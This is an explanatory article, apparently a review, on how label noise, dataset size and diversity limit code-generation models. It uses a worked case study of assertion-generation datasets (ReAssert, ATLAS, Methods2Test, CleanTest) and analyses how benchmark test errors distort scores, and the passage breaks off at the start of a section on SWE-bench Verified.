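# How label noise, dataset size and diversity limit the generalisation of code-generation models

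## What code-generation models are trained on and what generalising means

A code-generation model is a language model that takes text, such as a description of a function, an existing method or a bug report, and produces code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers don't write rules for how it does this, but collect a very large number of examples and adjust the model's parameters until its outputs resemble them. How well the model then handles new inputs depends heavily on whether those examples were correct, how many there were, and how many kinds of programming they covered.

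### The training pair

The basic unit of data is the training pair, one input together with the output the model should produce for it.

```python
# Input: a signature and a description
def is_leap(year):
    """Return True if year is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar."""

# Output: the body the model should write
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

Training on an input-output pair assumes that the output is correct for the input. Suppose a programmer writes a leap-year test as just `return year % 4 == 0`. The code runs, looks plausible and gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, but it is wrong for 1900 and 2100. A corpus that includes this code as a leap-year test contains a wrong label, and nothing in the file marks it as wrong.

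Other training pairs match a bug report with the patch that fixes it. *ReAssert* (White and Krinke, 2020) pairs a method with the assertions that test it. The output can also be a whole working session. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes coding data recorded from an agent, a model that acts in steps. The data includes all the agent's edits, tool calls and test outcomes.

### Three stages at which data enter

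In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text and code. This corpus isn't deliberately arranged into pairs of descriptions and code, but it contains many of them, because a Python function's description usually comes just before its code. Learning to predict that code therefore gives the model practice at generating code from a description. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained Codex, the OpenAI model whose descendants powered the GitHub Copilot assistant, on 159 GB of Python files from 54 million public repositories. Corpora have since become much larger. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports 22 trillion tokens of text and code for four of them.

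Supervised fine-tuning continues training a model on explicit input-output pairs. Chen and colleagues suspected that most Python on GitHub (classes, configuration files, scripts) has little to do with writing a function from a description, so they trained Codex further on about 50,000 problems with solutions that passed tests. The share of problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 28.8% to 37.7% on HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written problems.

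The third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), supplies no output at all. The model writes its own, a verifier such as a test suite scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) states the objective as the expected reward

J(θ) = E[ r(o) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, o is an output the model samples for a task drawn from the training set, and r(o) is its reward. The reward now does the work of the label, and it too can be wrong. If the tests for `is_leap` try only 2000, 2023 and 2024, the faulty one-line version passes all three.

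Fine-tuning usually comes before reinforcement learning, as in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*. *K2-Horizon* reverses this order for its largest model. It trains five specialist models by reinforcement learning, merges them, and closes the remaining gaps with a final round of fine-tuning.

### Why supervised training copies mistakes

For an input x and a given output y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, supervised training minimises the loss

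L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gives to each token of the output, having seen the input and the tokens before it. Making this sum small is the same as making the given output as probable as possible. The formula has no term for whether the output works.

Suppose that 70% of the training pairs for a leap-year function contain the correct body and 30% contain the faulty one. If the model gives probability p to the correct body and 1 − p to the faulty one, its average loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7. A model that fits these data perfectly will therefore write the faulty function in 30% of its samples.

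Experiments support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) took 16,899 single-statement bugs from open-source Java projects, each with its later fix, and estimated which versions had been in a large public training corpus. They then had models of 3 to 15 billion parameters complete the code, with five attempts per case. The models reproduced the buggy line far more often than the fix, and most often where the corpus held only the bug. But they also reproduced the bug more often than the fix where the corpus held neither version, or only the fix, so copying cannot be the whole cause. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that these bugs are natural mistakes that resemble common code. The sample also includes only places where a programmer once made a mistake, which probably biases the comparison. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025)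 similarly found that 44.44% of the bugs that models introduced were identical to the historical code before its fix.

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey and practical guide, contrasts learning from examples with learning from outcomes. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which learns from outcomes, a faulty reference solution does no harm as long as the tests were not derived from it.

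### Three kinds of generalisation

Generalisation is performance on inputs that were not in the training data, but inputs can be new in different ways. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on natural language, distinguishes six types, including generalisation across tasks, languages and domains. It also notes that researchers typically test fine-tuned models on examples held out at random from the dataset used for training. For code, it is enough to distinguish three cases.

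The mildest form of generalisation is to a new instance of a familiar task, as when a model that has learned to write functions from descriptions receives a description it has not seen. Randomly splitting a dataset into training and test sets measures only this form of generalisation.

Generalising to a new kind of task is a larger step. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Hybrid-Gym* that agents trained to resolve GitHub issues do not transfer reliably to writing tests or building libraries. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on four artificial exercises, such as finding a function from its description, and evaluated it on three real tasks that the exercises did not include. The training transferred to all three, but very unevenly, with gains of 25.4 percentage points on resolving issues, 7.9 on writing tests and 5.1 on building libraries.

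In the remaining case, the task stays the same but the project, programming language or domain is new. Xie and colleagues found that training on the repositories used in the evaluation did not inflate the gains, which suggests that a new project need not be much of an obstacle. A new language, however, can be a severe one. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) posed 80 problems that leading models solved completely in Python or JavaScript, but the same models scored 0–11% when they had to answer in deliberately strange languages such as Brainfuck and Whitespace.

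*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) superseded that result about three months later. It tested agents, which can adapt to a language while they work, on four of the five languages. The best score in each language was between 98.8% and 100%, while the weakest agent, Kimi K2.5, averaged 11.3%. How far a system generalises to a new language evidently depends on the model and its tools as well as on its training data.

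### Exact match and pass@k

Exact match is the share of outputs identical to the reference. It can be calculated without running any code, but it counts correct code as wrong if it differs from the reference. A model that answers the leap-year request with `return calendar.isleap(year)` has written correct code (given the import) but scores zero. Chen and colleagues' main objection to matching was that a reference solution has a vast number of equivalents, which cannot be identified by comparing text. If the reference itself is faulty, exact match rewards outputs that reproduce the fault.

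Their alternative was to run the code. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests. To estimate it for one problem, generate n programs, with n at least k, count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that a random handful of k contains only failures. Say that 3 of 10 programs pass. Then pass@1 is 0.3, and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, gives 0.83; Chen and colleagues showed that it is biased, and on average it comes out too low. The benchmark score is the mean over all problems. The choice of k matters a good deal: the largest Codex model scored 28.8% at k = 1 and 72.3% at k = 100.

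### Noise, size and diversity

*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on faults in training data and in generated code. Its taxonomy includes incorrect samples, redundancy, imbalance and inadequate diversity. The review found few studies that isolate one property of a dataset while holding the model and how it is used constant. This helps explain why people confuse these properties.

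Label noise means training pairs whose output is wrong for their input, or incorrect rewards for programs. The noise rate, η, is the share of labels that are wrong, so 1,500 bad pairs among 10,000 give η = 0.15. Even a correct sorting function is a wrong label if it is paired with a description of a search function. Random errors are unrelated to the content of the example and tend to average out. Systematic errors, like the short leap-year rule, recur for the same kind of input or output, and a model can learn them.

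Dataset size can be measured in training examples or tokens, and the choice affects how datasets compare. *K2-Horizon* lists one set of programming solutions with written-out reasoning, at 101 million documents and 761 billion tokens, and another without it, at 210 million documents and 790 billion tokens. The second set has about twice as many documents but nearly the same number of tokens. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that some snippets appear dozens or even hundreds of times in public code, so a dataset's size is hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes duplicates.

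Diversity is how many different kinds of task the data contain, how different those kinds are from one another and how evenly the data represent them. Coverage is the share of tasks met in use whose kind appears in the training data. Data that vary in many ways can still be uniform in a way that nobody checked. *K2-Horizon* carefully varied the wording, difficulty and style of its agent tasks but kept every repository in a folder called `/workspace`. When an evaluation put the repository elsewhere, the model still looked for `/workspace`, and its pass rate fell by 40%.

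A training corpus can fall short on label accuracy, size or diversity alone, as an invented example shows. A company wants a model that writes five kinds of function, all equally common in its work: text handling, dates, file reading, database queries and arithmetic.

| Version of the corpus | Distinct pairs | Noise rate η | Kinds of task | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 100,000 | 0.01 | 5 | 100% |
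| Noisy | 100,000 | 0.40 | 5 | 100% |
| Small | 50 | 0 | 5 | 100% |
| Narrow | 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 (text handling) | 20% |

The noisy version has many varied examples, but a script has attached two in five descriptions to the next function in the file instead of the one they describe. Every example in the small version is correct, but ten examples about dates cannot cover leap years, time zones, month ends and all the formats people type. Pretraining would reduce this problem, since the model would already have learned something about dates. The narrow version is the most misleading, because the model would do well on a random split of this data, where every held-out example is also about text handling. Only after deployment would the company discover the model's failures on the other four fifths of the company's work.

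### Where pairs come from, and why the links go wrong

Researchers mine training pairs from places where programmers have left two related things together, because hardly anyone writes pairs by hand in the numbers a model needs. *Pitfalls in Language Models for Code Intelligence* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2023) names GitHub and the question site Stack Overflow as the most popular sources. GitHub provides functions with comments, code changes with commit messages, and methods with tests, while Stack Overflow provides questions with answers. Programming contests add problem statements with judged solutions. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes newer synthetic collections, in which models generate instructions with solutions, or questions with solutions and tests.

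The mined pairs share a weakness. Usually the programmer never recorded the link, so a script has to guess it from a name, a position or a date. Take this Java test, whose author wanted to check `add`:

```java
@Test
void bookGoesIntoCart() {
    cart.add(book);
    int n = cart.size();
    assertEquals(1, n);
}
```

*Natural Language-Programming Language Software Traceability Link Recovery Needs More than Textual Similarity* (2025) describes a rule that assumes the function called just before the assertion is the one under test. Here it picks `size`, so the pair is wrong. *SAGA* (2023) uses two other rules. The first matches names and finds nothing here, because no method is called `bookGoesIntoCart`. The second selects the method called from the most-used class if there is only one. This test calls two, so the rule misses a pair but creates no error. Names are unreliable in any case, because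 developers do not regularly follow naming conventions and a test's name may not cover every method it checks (*Mining unit test cases to synthesize API usage examples*, 2022). Loosening the match produces more pairs but also more mistakes, such as pairing a test of one class's `equals` with another class's `equals`.

Comments and commit messages are also noisy. She et al. collected measurements showing noise in 31% to 66% of the data in four benchmarks of code with comments, over a third of the code-search collection CodeSearchNet, and about 16% of the messages in one commit benchmark. These figures are not values of η, because they include duplicates, empty methods and messages written by bots, and because the filters could miss a fluent comment that describes the wrong behaviour.

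A pull request, a proposed change to a project, records the version of the code it starts from, but this record can be misleading. *K2-Horizon* found that in about 15% of pull requests, the change had been written against a different version, because the project had changed in the meantime. A script that uses the recorded version can mix other people's edits into the patch, so *K2-Horizon* used the last common ancestor of the two branches instead.

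Contest solutions are more reliably matched to their problem statements, since the sites have already judged them, but the sites often hide their tests. Chen and colleagues had to rebuild tests from the examples in the problem statements and from the sites' responses to deliberately wrong submissions. Some descriptions of the problems they extracted from software projects left out so much that a valid solution could fail the tests. They therefore had Codex try each problem 100 times and discarded those it never solved, which removed ambiguous problems but also sound ones that were too hard for Codex.

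When a model writes the training data, each output is produced for a given task, but it may be wrong. The *K2-Horizon* team synthesised 259 million programming tasks and left much of its training data unverified, on the view that even an unsuccessful session can teach a model to explore a repository, plan and recover from errors. The team was stricter about reinforcement learning, using only the 38,000 task environments it rated as high quality out of roughly 64,000 that passed automatic validation.

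## A case with all three limits: learning to write test assertions

A unit test runs one small piece of a program and checks the result. The check is an assertion, such as `assertEquals(1, cart.size())`, which fails unless the cart holds exactly one item. White and Krinke built ReAssert in 2020 to write assertions for Java methods, and they had to work with few examples, wrong links and narrow data. Their models are long out of date, but the case is still worth studying because they explained how they built their data and later researchers measured several things they had to guess.

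ReAssert works from the method alone, so the developer doesn't need to have started writing the test. It learns from each software project separately, using pairs mined from that project's existing tests.

### Linking a test to the method it checks

To build the pairs, White and Krinke used names to decide which method each test checks. Running a test doesn't identify that method, because the test also calls methods that only prepare or inspect objects. Their strict rule removes the word "test" and then requires the full names, including the class, to match. Their relaxed rule compares only the names of the test and the method. An invented banking project shows the difference.

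| Test | Method | Strict rule | Relaxed rule | Correct link? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `AccountTest.testDeposit` | `Account.deposit` | links | links | yes |
| `SavingsTest.testDeposit` | `Account.deposit` | no link | links | yes |
| `AccountTest.testDeposit` | `PointsCard.deposit` | no link | links | no |
| `AccountTest.testDepositRejectsNegative` | `Account.deposit` | no link | no link | yes |

Precision is the share of a rule's links that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct links that the rule finds. If a wrong link is the only possible error in a training pair, the noise rate η is 1 minus the precision.

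*TCTracer* (White and Krinke, 2022) tested such rules against 218 hand-checked links in four Java projects. The naming rule found 24 of the links and produced no wrong ones (100% precision, 11% recall). A looser version, which only required the test's name to contain the method's name, averaged 91% precision and 35% recall. Choosing the last method called before the assertion averaged 63% precision and 62% recall.

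The perfect precision is based on only 24 links. A rule that was right 88% of the time would get 24 in a row right about one time in twenty. The task was also easier because the rule considered only methods that had run during the test. Without that information, its precision was 93% and its recall was 9%.

Recall is low mainly because developers write several tests for one method and give each a descriptive name. In the Commons Collections library, `testDisjunctionAsUnionMinusIntersection` and `testDisjunctionAsSymmetricDifference` both check `disjunction`, and the naming rule misses both. Names work much better for linking tests to whole classes. Van Rompaey and Demeyer (2009), in *Establishing traceability links between unit test cases and units under test*, found that they gave perfect precision and recall on 59 such links.

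### Relaxed links for training, strict links for evaluation

White and Krinke trained on the relaxed links and evaluated on the strict ones. They wanted as many training pairs as possible, especially in the smaller projects, and expected some wrong links to be harmless. For example, tests of `equals` methods usually look much alike, so a model can learn their general form even from a mismatched pair. Whether the benefit of the extra pairs outweighs the harm from the extra errors depends on how many of each the relaxed rule adds, but White and Krinke didn't report that rule's precision.

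A wrong link in the evaluation set pairs a method with assertions that belong to another method, so a model loses marks for writing the right ones. If 30% of the evaluation pairs had wrong links, a model that always wrote the right assertions would score only about 70%. White and Krinke therefore divided the strict links between a validation set, for adjusting the models, and a test set, with at most 100 in each. They added any left over to the training data, and removed from it every link that also appeared in the other two sets.

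However, strict links produce a biased sample of tests. A test named exactly after its method is often the basic one, while a test like `testDepositRejectsNegative` covers a special case. Both rules exclude the second kind, so ReAssert's training data mostly lacked such tests, and its scores don't measure how well it handles them.

### Five projects, and no benefit from the largest

White and Krinke tried three models on each project. The first, TestNMT, is their own earlier model, a recurrent network that reads and writes a sequence one token at a time. The second is a recurrent model that can also copy words from its input. Watson, Tufano and colleagues (2020) designed it for their system ATLAS in *On Learning Meaningful Assert Statements for Unit Test Cases*. The third, Reformer, is a version of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, that uses less memory.

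The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of generated assertions that exactly matched a developer's with the share of developers' assertions that the model reproduced.

| Project | Training pairs | Test pairs | TestNMT | ATLAS model | Reformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EJML (matrix algebra) | 26,999 | 100 | 27 | 24 | 19 |
| ND4J (numerical arrays) | 5,728 | 50 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Stanford CoreNLP (language processing) | 3,930 | 100 | 35 | 31 | 29 |
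| DL4J (deep learning) | 2,122 | 68 | 16 | 10 | 7 |
| Apache OpenNLP (language processing) | 2,027 | 66 | 23 | 26 | 15 |

EJML has almost seven times as many training pairs as CoreNLP, but every model did better on CoreNLP. ND4J has the second-largest training set and the worst scores. For TestNMT, the rank correlation between training-set size and score is just 0.1, where 1 would mean that more data always went with a better score. (TestNMT's score on ND4J is probably nearer 6. White and Krinke give 15% as the share of its assertions that matched, but their own counts, 10 out of 118, give 8%.)

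A rough calculation suggests that an unusually large share of ND4J's training links were wrong. Strict links went to the validation and test sets first, so where those sets held fewer than 100 links, they contain every strict link in the project. ND4J had 99 strict links. If the strict rule found 11% of the true links there, as it did in the *TCTracer* projects, ND4J had about 900 true links, leaving about 800 for training. At most 14% of its 5,728 training pairs could then be correct. The same calculation gives at most 53% for OpenNLP and 51% for DL4J.

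These figures are very uncertain because the strict rule's recall ranged from 7% to 16% across the four projects in which White and Krinke measured it. But across that range, ND4J's ceiling stays below 25%, while those of OpenNLP and DL4J stay above 30%. ND4J's ceiling could exceed 25% only if its developers followed the naming convention more rarely than those of any of the four measured projects. Because of the limit of 100, the number of strict links in EJML and CoreNLP is unknown, so the calculation can't explain why CoreNLP came first.

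### The ranking reverses on ATLAS

White and Krinke then trained the three models on the data that Watson and colleagues had collected for ATLAS, which consists of 188,154 tests from 9,275 projects. Each test has a single assertion, and Watson and colleagues had treated the last method called before the assertion, or the one called inside it, as the method under test. On 18,817 assertions held out from training, TestNMT matched 7%, the ATLAS model 18% and Reformer 28%. On most of the single projects, TestNMT had done best and Reformer worst.

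White and Krinke inferred that the single projects had limited the models, most likely because they had too little data, too little diversity or too much noise. They thought TestNMT was good at learning a small set of common assertions, while Reformer generalised better once it had varied examples. Consistent with this, TestNMT generated only 470 different assertions across the 18,817 cases, while Reformer generated 13,331.

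But TestNMT came last for a simpler reason. All three models had a limited vocabulary, and the training data replaced rarer words with an "unknown" marker. TestNMT cannot turn the marker back into a word. On the ATLAS data, 80% of its assertions contained the marker, so they could not match the reference assertions.

The ATLAS model and Reformer make a fairer comparison. Reformer was behind on all five projects and ten percentage points ahead on the large collection, which is what one would expect if it needed more or more varied data. Even so, much else changed between the two experiments:

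- The number of pairs and the number of projects rose together, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of diversity.
- The input now included the rest of the test as well as the method, and the output was always a single assertion.
- Watson and colleagues had removed about 280,000 of some 750,000 single-assertion tests because the assertion needed a word found neither in the vocabulary nor in the input. That made the remaining task easier and less varied.

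Exact matching also gave credit for some assertions that check nothing. Developers sometimes write `assertTrue(true)` as a placeholder, and the three models together produced 253 exact matches by reproducing it. This systematic noise raises the score because the placeholder appears in both the training and the test data.

### How far the inference holds

The best evidence for a diversity limit is White and Krinke's observation that some assertions in the single-project test sets resembled nothing in the training data. No model could have reproduced those assertions, whatever its design, and cleaning the links would not have helped. White and Krinke didn't count such assertions, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall they explain.

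Comparing the five projects can't separate the effects of the three causes, because no factor varied alone. CoreNLP may have cleaner links than EJML, more repetitive tests, or developers whose assertions are easier to predict. The table does show that the number of pairs is not enough to predict the score. White and Krinke did not train on random subsets of EJML's 26,999 pairs, which would have isolated the effect of size, or correct the links in one of those subsets, which would have isolated the effect of noise.

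He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Focal Methods in Deep-Learning-Based Approaches for Assertion Generation*, came closer to isolating the effect of the links between tests and methods. They first found that the last-call rule used for ATLAS had a precision of 43.38% and a recall of 38.42%, so more than half of its links were wrong. They then kept the ATLAS tests but chose the methods again, using seven different rules. Retraining on the new links made two of three models more accurate: the ATLAS model and one based on T5, a pretrained Transformer.

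Part of that gain may have come from making the training inputs more like the ones used in evaluation. The original ATLAS rule used the assertion's contents to create links, which is impossible when a developer asks for an assertion that doesn't exist yet. The new links were created without using those contents.

The 43.38% precision of the ATLAS links also does less harm than it would in ReAssert. In ReAssert the method is the whole input, so a wrong link makes the pair nonsense. An ATLAS pair still contains the rest of the right test, which may be enough to work out the assertion. *AsserT5* (Primbs, Fein and Fraser, 2025) measured how much the method contributes. On tests with one assertion, the model matched 37.23% of assertions when given only the test and 43.95% when also given the method. On tests with up to ten assertions, where the other assertions serve as examples, the difference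 shrank to about 3.4 points.

### What CleanTest counts as noise

In *Methods2Test*, Tufano, Deng and colleagues (2022) used stricter rules to assemble a larger collection of 780,944 pairs from 91,385 Java projects. They matched each test class to a class by folder and name, then looked for a method with the test's name. If there was none, they accepted a method only when it was the only one in that class that the test called. They discarded tests that remained unlinked. When they checked 97 pairs by hand, 90.72% had correct links, which puts η at about 0.09.

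Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, examined 50,000 of these pairs, sorted the faults into eight types and built a filter, CleanTest, to find them automatically. CleanTest flagged 43.52% of the pairs in Methods2Test and 29.65% of those in ATLAS. A pair can have several faults, so the figures for the individual types add up to more than the total.

| Type of noise | Methods2Test | ATLAS |
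|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary annotations (tags such as `@Override` in the method's code) | 41.64% | 0.01% |
| No relevance (the test doesn't call the method) | 12.70% | 0% |
| Low coverage (the test runs almost none of the method's branches) | 3.95% | 0.77% |
| Ambiguous data types | 3.08% | 0.01% |
| Syntax errors | 1.11% | 28.74% |
| Empty exception handling | 0.68% | 0.56% |
| Missing implementation | 0.34% | 0.03% |
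| Text in a language other than English | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| Any of the eight | 43.52% | 29.65% |

Most of this isn't label noise. In Methods2Test, most of the total comes from annotations, and the other seven types together add less than two percentage points. An annotation takes up space in the input, but the test still belongs to the method. In ATLAS, nearly all the flagged pairs have syntax errors, which Zhang and colleagues suspect came from cutting code into incomplete fragments. The closest figure to a rate of wrong links between tests and methods is the 12.70% of Methods2Test pairs marked irrelevant. That is reasonably close to the 9% that Tufano and colleagues found by hand, given that they checked only 97 pairs.

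The totals also imply that at least 85% of the irrelevant pairs contain annotations, about twice the share expected by chance. One possible reason is the annotation `@Override`, which programmers use to mark a method that replaces an inherited one. Such methods often share a name with methods in other classes, so a rule based on names easily picks the wrong one. In the example of an irrelevant pair that Zhang and colleagues give, an `@Override` method called `getWeight` is paired with a test called `testGetWeight` that actually calls `getMatchingWeight`.

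The zero for ATLAS is misleading. CleanTest accepts a pair as relevant if the test calls a method with the right name and the right number and types of parameters. The ATLAS rule always chooses a method that the test calls, so its pairs pass automatically, even when the test calls that method for some purpose other than testing it. The cart test from the previous section, for example, would pass with `size` as its method. Zhang and colleagues credit the zero to rigorous preprocessing, but He, Huang and colleagues had found that most of the links made by the ATLAS rule were wrong.

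### What cleaning gained

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the original and the cleaned data, then had them write tests for methods from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. Branch coverage is the share of a method's possible paths at each decision, such as the two sides of an `if`, that the tests run. A test finds a bug if it fails on the faulty code and passes on the repaired code. These are the results for Methods2Test:

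| Model | Branch coverage, original | Branch coverage, cleaned | Bugs found, original | Bugs found, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.72% | 2.31% | 14 | 16 |
| AthenaTest | 3.07% | 3.68% | 17 | 24 |
| StarCoder | 5.79% | 5.83% | 15 | 18 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 12.41% | 15.94% | 14 | 17 |

The cleaned data gave better results in all eight comparisons, but the headline figure overstates the gain. Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 67% in branch coverage, but much of this comes from CodeBERT, whose coverage tripled from less than 1%. Averaging the models' coverages before calculating the improvement gives a rise from 5.5% to 6.9%, or about 26%. For ATLAS they report 39%, and the same method gives about 29%. They also summarise the increase in bugs found as 21.42%, but that figure is for CodeLlama alone. The four models together found 75 bugs, up from 60, an increase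 of 25%.

The comparison also favours the cleaned data, because Zhang and colleagues ran CleanTest on the Defects4J methods too. Only the models trained on cleaned code were therefore tested on inputs that looked like their training data. The researchers also did not train control models on a dataset with the same number of pairs removed at random.

They did, however, add the filters one at a time for CodeLlama. Filtering for syntax, which includes the annotations, raised branch coverage from 12.41% to 13.39%. Adding the relevance filter, which removes wrong links, raised it to 15.30%, and adding the coverage filter raised it to 15.94%. More than half of the gain came with the relevance filter, although annotations made up almost all of the flagged data. The number of bugs found was 14 with no filter, 14 with the syntax filter, 15 with relevance added and 17 with all three. These differences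 are small and could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues write in one place that they remove the annotations and in another that they eliminate the data containing them, so it is hard to say how much the dataset's size changed at each step. If they dropped whole pairs, the syntax filter had already removed most of the irrelevant ones, and the relevance filter could have removed at most about 2% of the original dataset. A gain of nearly two points from removing so few pairs would be surprising. If they only deleted the annotations, the relevance filter could have removed the full 12.70%, and the gain is easier to believe.

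### Matching a developer and finding a bug

More recent models match developers' assertions far more often, but they have not improved as much at finding bugs. AsserT5, which Primbs and colleagues fine-tuned on pairs from Methods2Test, matched up to 59.5% of assertions exactly. They then took 244 developer-written tests that reveal 138 bugs in Defects4J, removed from each test the assertion that had caught the bug, and had the model write a new one. The new assertions caught 33 of the bugs.

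Primbs and colleagues trained one version on ordinary code and another on code in which placeholders replaced names and constants. The placeholder version had the best matching score, 59.5%, but found only 20 bugs. The ordinary version scored 51.2% and found those 33. Of the ordinary version's 244 assertions, 60 didn't compile, 84 failed even on the repaired code, and 45 passed on both the faulty and the repaired code. Some errors were tiny, such as `assertFalse(success)` in place of `assertTrue(success)`.

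Primbs and colleagues trace part of the problem to how tests are linked to the methods they test. Methods2Test discards any test it can't link, so it over-represents tests that follow naming conventions. Real projects contain tests with names like `testIssue1024`, and some put their assertions in separate helper methods. The strict linking rules made the pairs cleaner but less diverse, much as the strict links did in ReAssert's evaluation.

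The effect of dataset size is also hard to isolate here. AsserT5's matching score rose from 43.95% to 51.21% as the dataset grew from 140,897 examples to 555,883, but the larger set included tests with up to ten assertions, so each input also gave the model more to imitate. Primbs and colleagues attribute the improvement to that extra context.

Other researchers now supply such examples deliberately. *Improving Deep Assertion Generation via Fine-Tuning Retrieval-Augmented Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) combines fine-tuned models with retrieved examples. Four of these models were 7.91% to 12.70% more accurate than EditAS, an earlier retrieval-based system. *An Empirical Study of Assertion Generation Strategies for LLM-Based Test Oracles* compares several ways of prompting a 20-billion-parameter model on 811 tests from ten projects. The model's code compiled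 most often when the prompt included the developers' existing assertions. As with AsserT5, the method that best imitated developers wasn't the best at finding faults. Plain generation came closest to the developers' wording, while asking the model to reason step by step found the largest share of real bugs.

*Agent-Based Test Assertion Generation via Diverse Perspective Aggregation* (2026) divides the task into smaller decisions, such as which kind of assertion to use, to give the model more guidance. It still describes the usual input as a method and the unfinished test. A person or a rule must first identify that method, and Primbs and colleagues found that simple rules often couldn't do so for the tests in Defects4J.

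## Measuring generalisation when the benchmarks contain errors

A benchmark score measures generalisation only if the tests accept correct programs and reject wrong ones. If the tests are too lax, they can overstate how well a model generalises by accepting faulty code, such as a leap-year function that checks only whether the year is divisible by four. Overly strict tests can make a model seem more limited than it is, because they reject correct solutions. A model's score can also rise without any improvement in generalisation if it saw the task during training.

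### How test errors change a score

A false positive is a wrong program that the tests accept, and a false negative is a correct program that they reject. Let FP be the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and FN the share of correct programs that they reject. Youden's index combines the two:

J = (1 − FN) − FP.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) uses the index J for verifiers in reinforcement learning, but the index applies equally to benchmarks. J is 1 for perfect tests and 0 for tests that accept correct and wrong programs equally often. Tests with J = 0 give every model the same score on average.

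Let a be a model's true accuracy. A share a of its programs is correct, and 1 − FN of those pass. The remaining 1 − a are wrong, and FP of those pass. So

observed accuracy = a(1 − FN) + (1 − a)FP = FP + J × a.

With FN = 0.10 and FP = 0.15, J is 0.75, and 100 tasks give these results:

| True accuracy | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
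| 0% | 0 | 15 | 15% |
| 60% | 54 | 6 | 60% |
| 80% | 72 | 3 | 75% |
| 100% | 90 | 0 | 90% |

A real gain of 20 percentage points, from 60% to 80%, appears as a gain of 15, because every difference is multiplied by J, here 0.75. At 60%, the score happens to be right because, of every 100 programs, six wrong ones pass and six correct ones fail. Models below 60% score too high and those above it too low, which can look like a plateau in ability. Detecting the same real gain also takes about 1.8 times (1/J²) as many tasks.

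Anyone who knows both error rates can reverse the calculation. An observed 75% gives a = (0.75 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 80%. But this assumes that the error rates are the same for every model, which is a poor assumption.

Published "false-positive rates" often can't be used in the formula because they are shares of the passing programs, not of the wrong ones. In the 80% row, 3 of the 75 passing programs are wrong, which gives a rate of 4%, although FP is 15%. For example, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) submitted 216 patches that had passed its own tests to the official judge of LeetCode, a programming-practice site, and the judge rejected four of them (1.85%).

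### HumanEval with 80 times as many tests

HumanEval originally averaged 9.6 tests per problem. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average to 764. They had ChatGPT write about 30 inputs for each problem, varied them automatically (for example, by adding 1 to a number or deleting an item from a list), and compared each program's output with that of a reference solution. Scores fell for almost all of the 26 models, by up to 19.3% of their original value at pass@1 and 28.9% at pass@100.

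Their scores also allow a rough estimate of FP, if one treats the extended tests as the truth. These are the counts for four of the models, with one program per problem:

| Model | Passed original tests | Passed extended tests | Failed extended tests | Wrong programs the original tests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 15B | 56 | 48 | 116 | 8 (7%) |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 117 | 110 | 54 | 7 (13%) |
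| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 60 | 16 (27%) |
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 39 | 20 (51%) |

The false-positive rate (FP), the share of wrong programs that pass the original tests, differs between these models. It was about half for GPT-4, perhaps because a strong model's mistakes are often confined to rare cases. These differences also changed the ranking: Phind-CodeLlama solved three fewer problems than ChatGPT on the original tests but six more on the extended ones. A constant FP would have narrowed the gap between them but could not have reversed it.

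Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions (11%). Ten had faulty logic, five missed special cases and three were too slow. One of them checks dates with these lines:

```python
if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the function rejects the 31st of every month, including 31 December 1999. None of the original tests exposed the mistake.

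Extended tests also contain errors. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about 3 tests per problem, and its extended version has about 105. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) audited 2,821 cases in which a small model's program passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed that the program was wrong in only 47.57% of them. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) offers one reason: the problem descriptions often don't specify the behaviour that the hidden tests check. If half of GPT-4's 20 rejected programs on HumanEval were acceptable, its FP would be about a third instead of a half.

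### Wrong patches that pass SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub issues that developers have already fixed, and grades a model's patch with the tests that came with the fix. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that software engineers reviewed for OpenAI in 2024.

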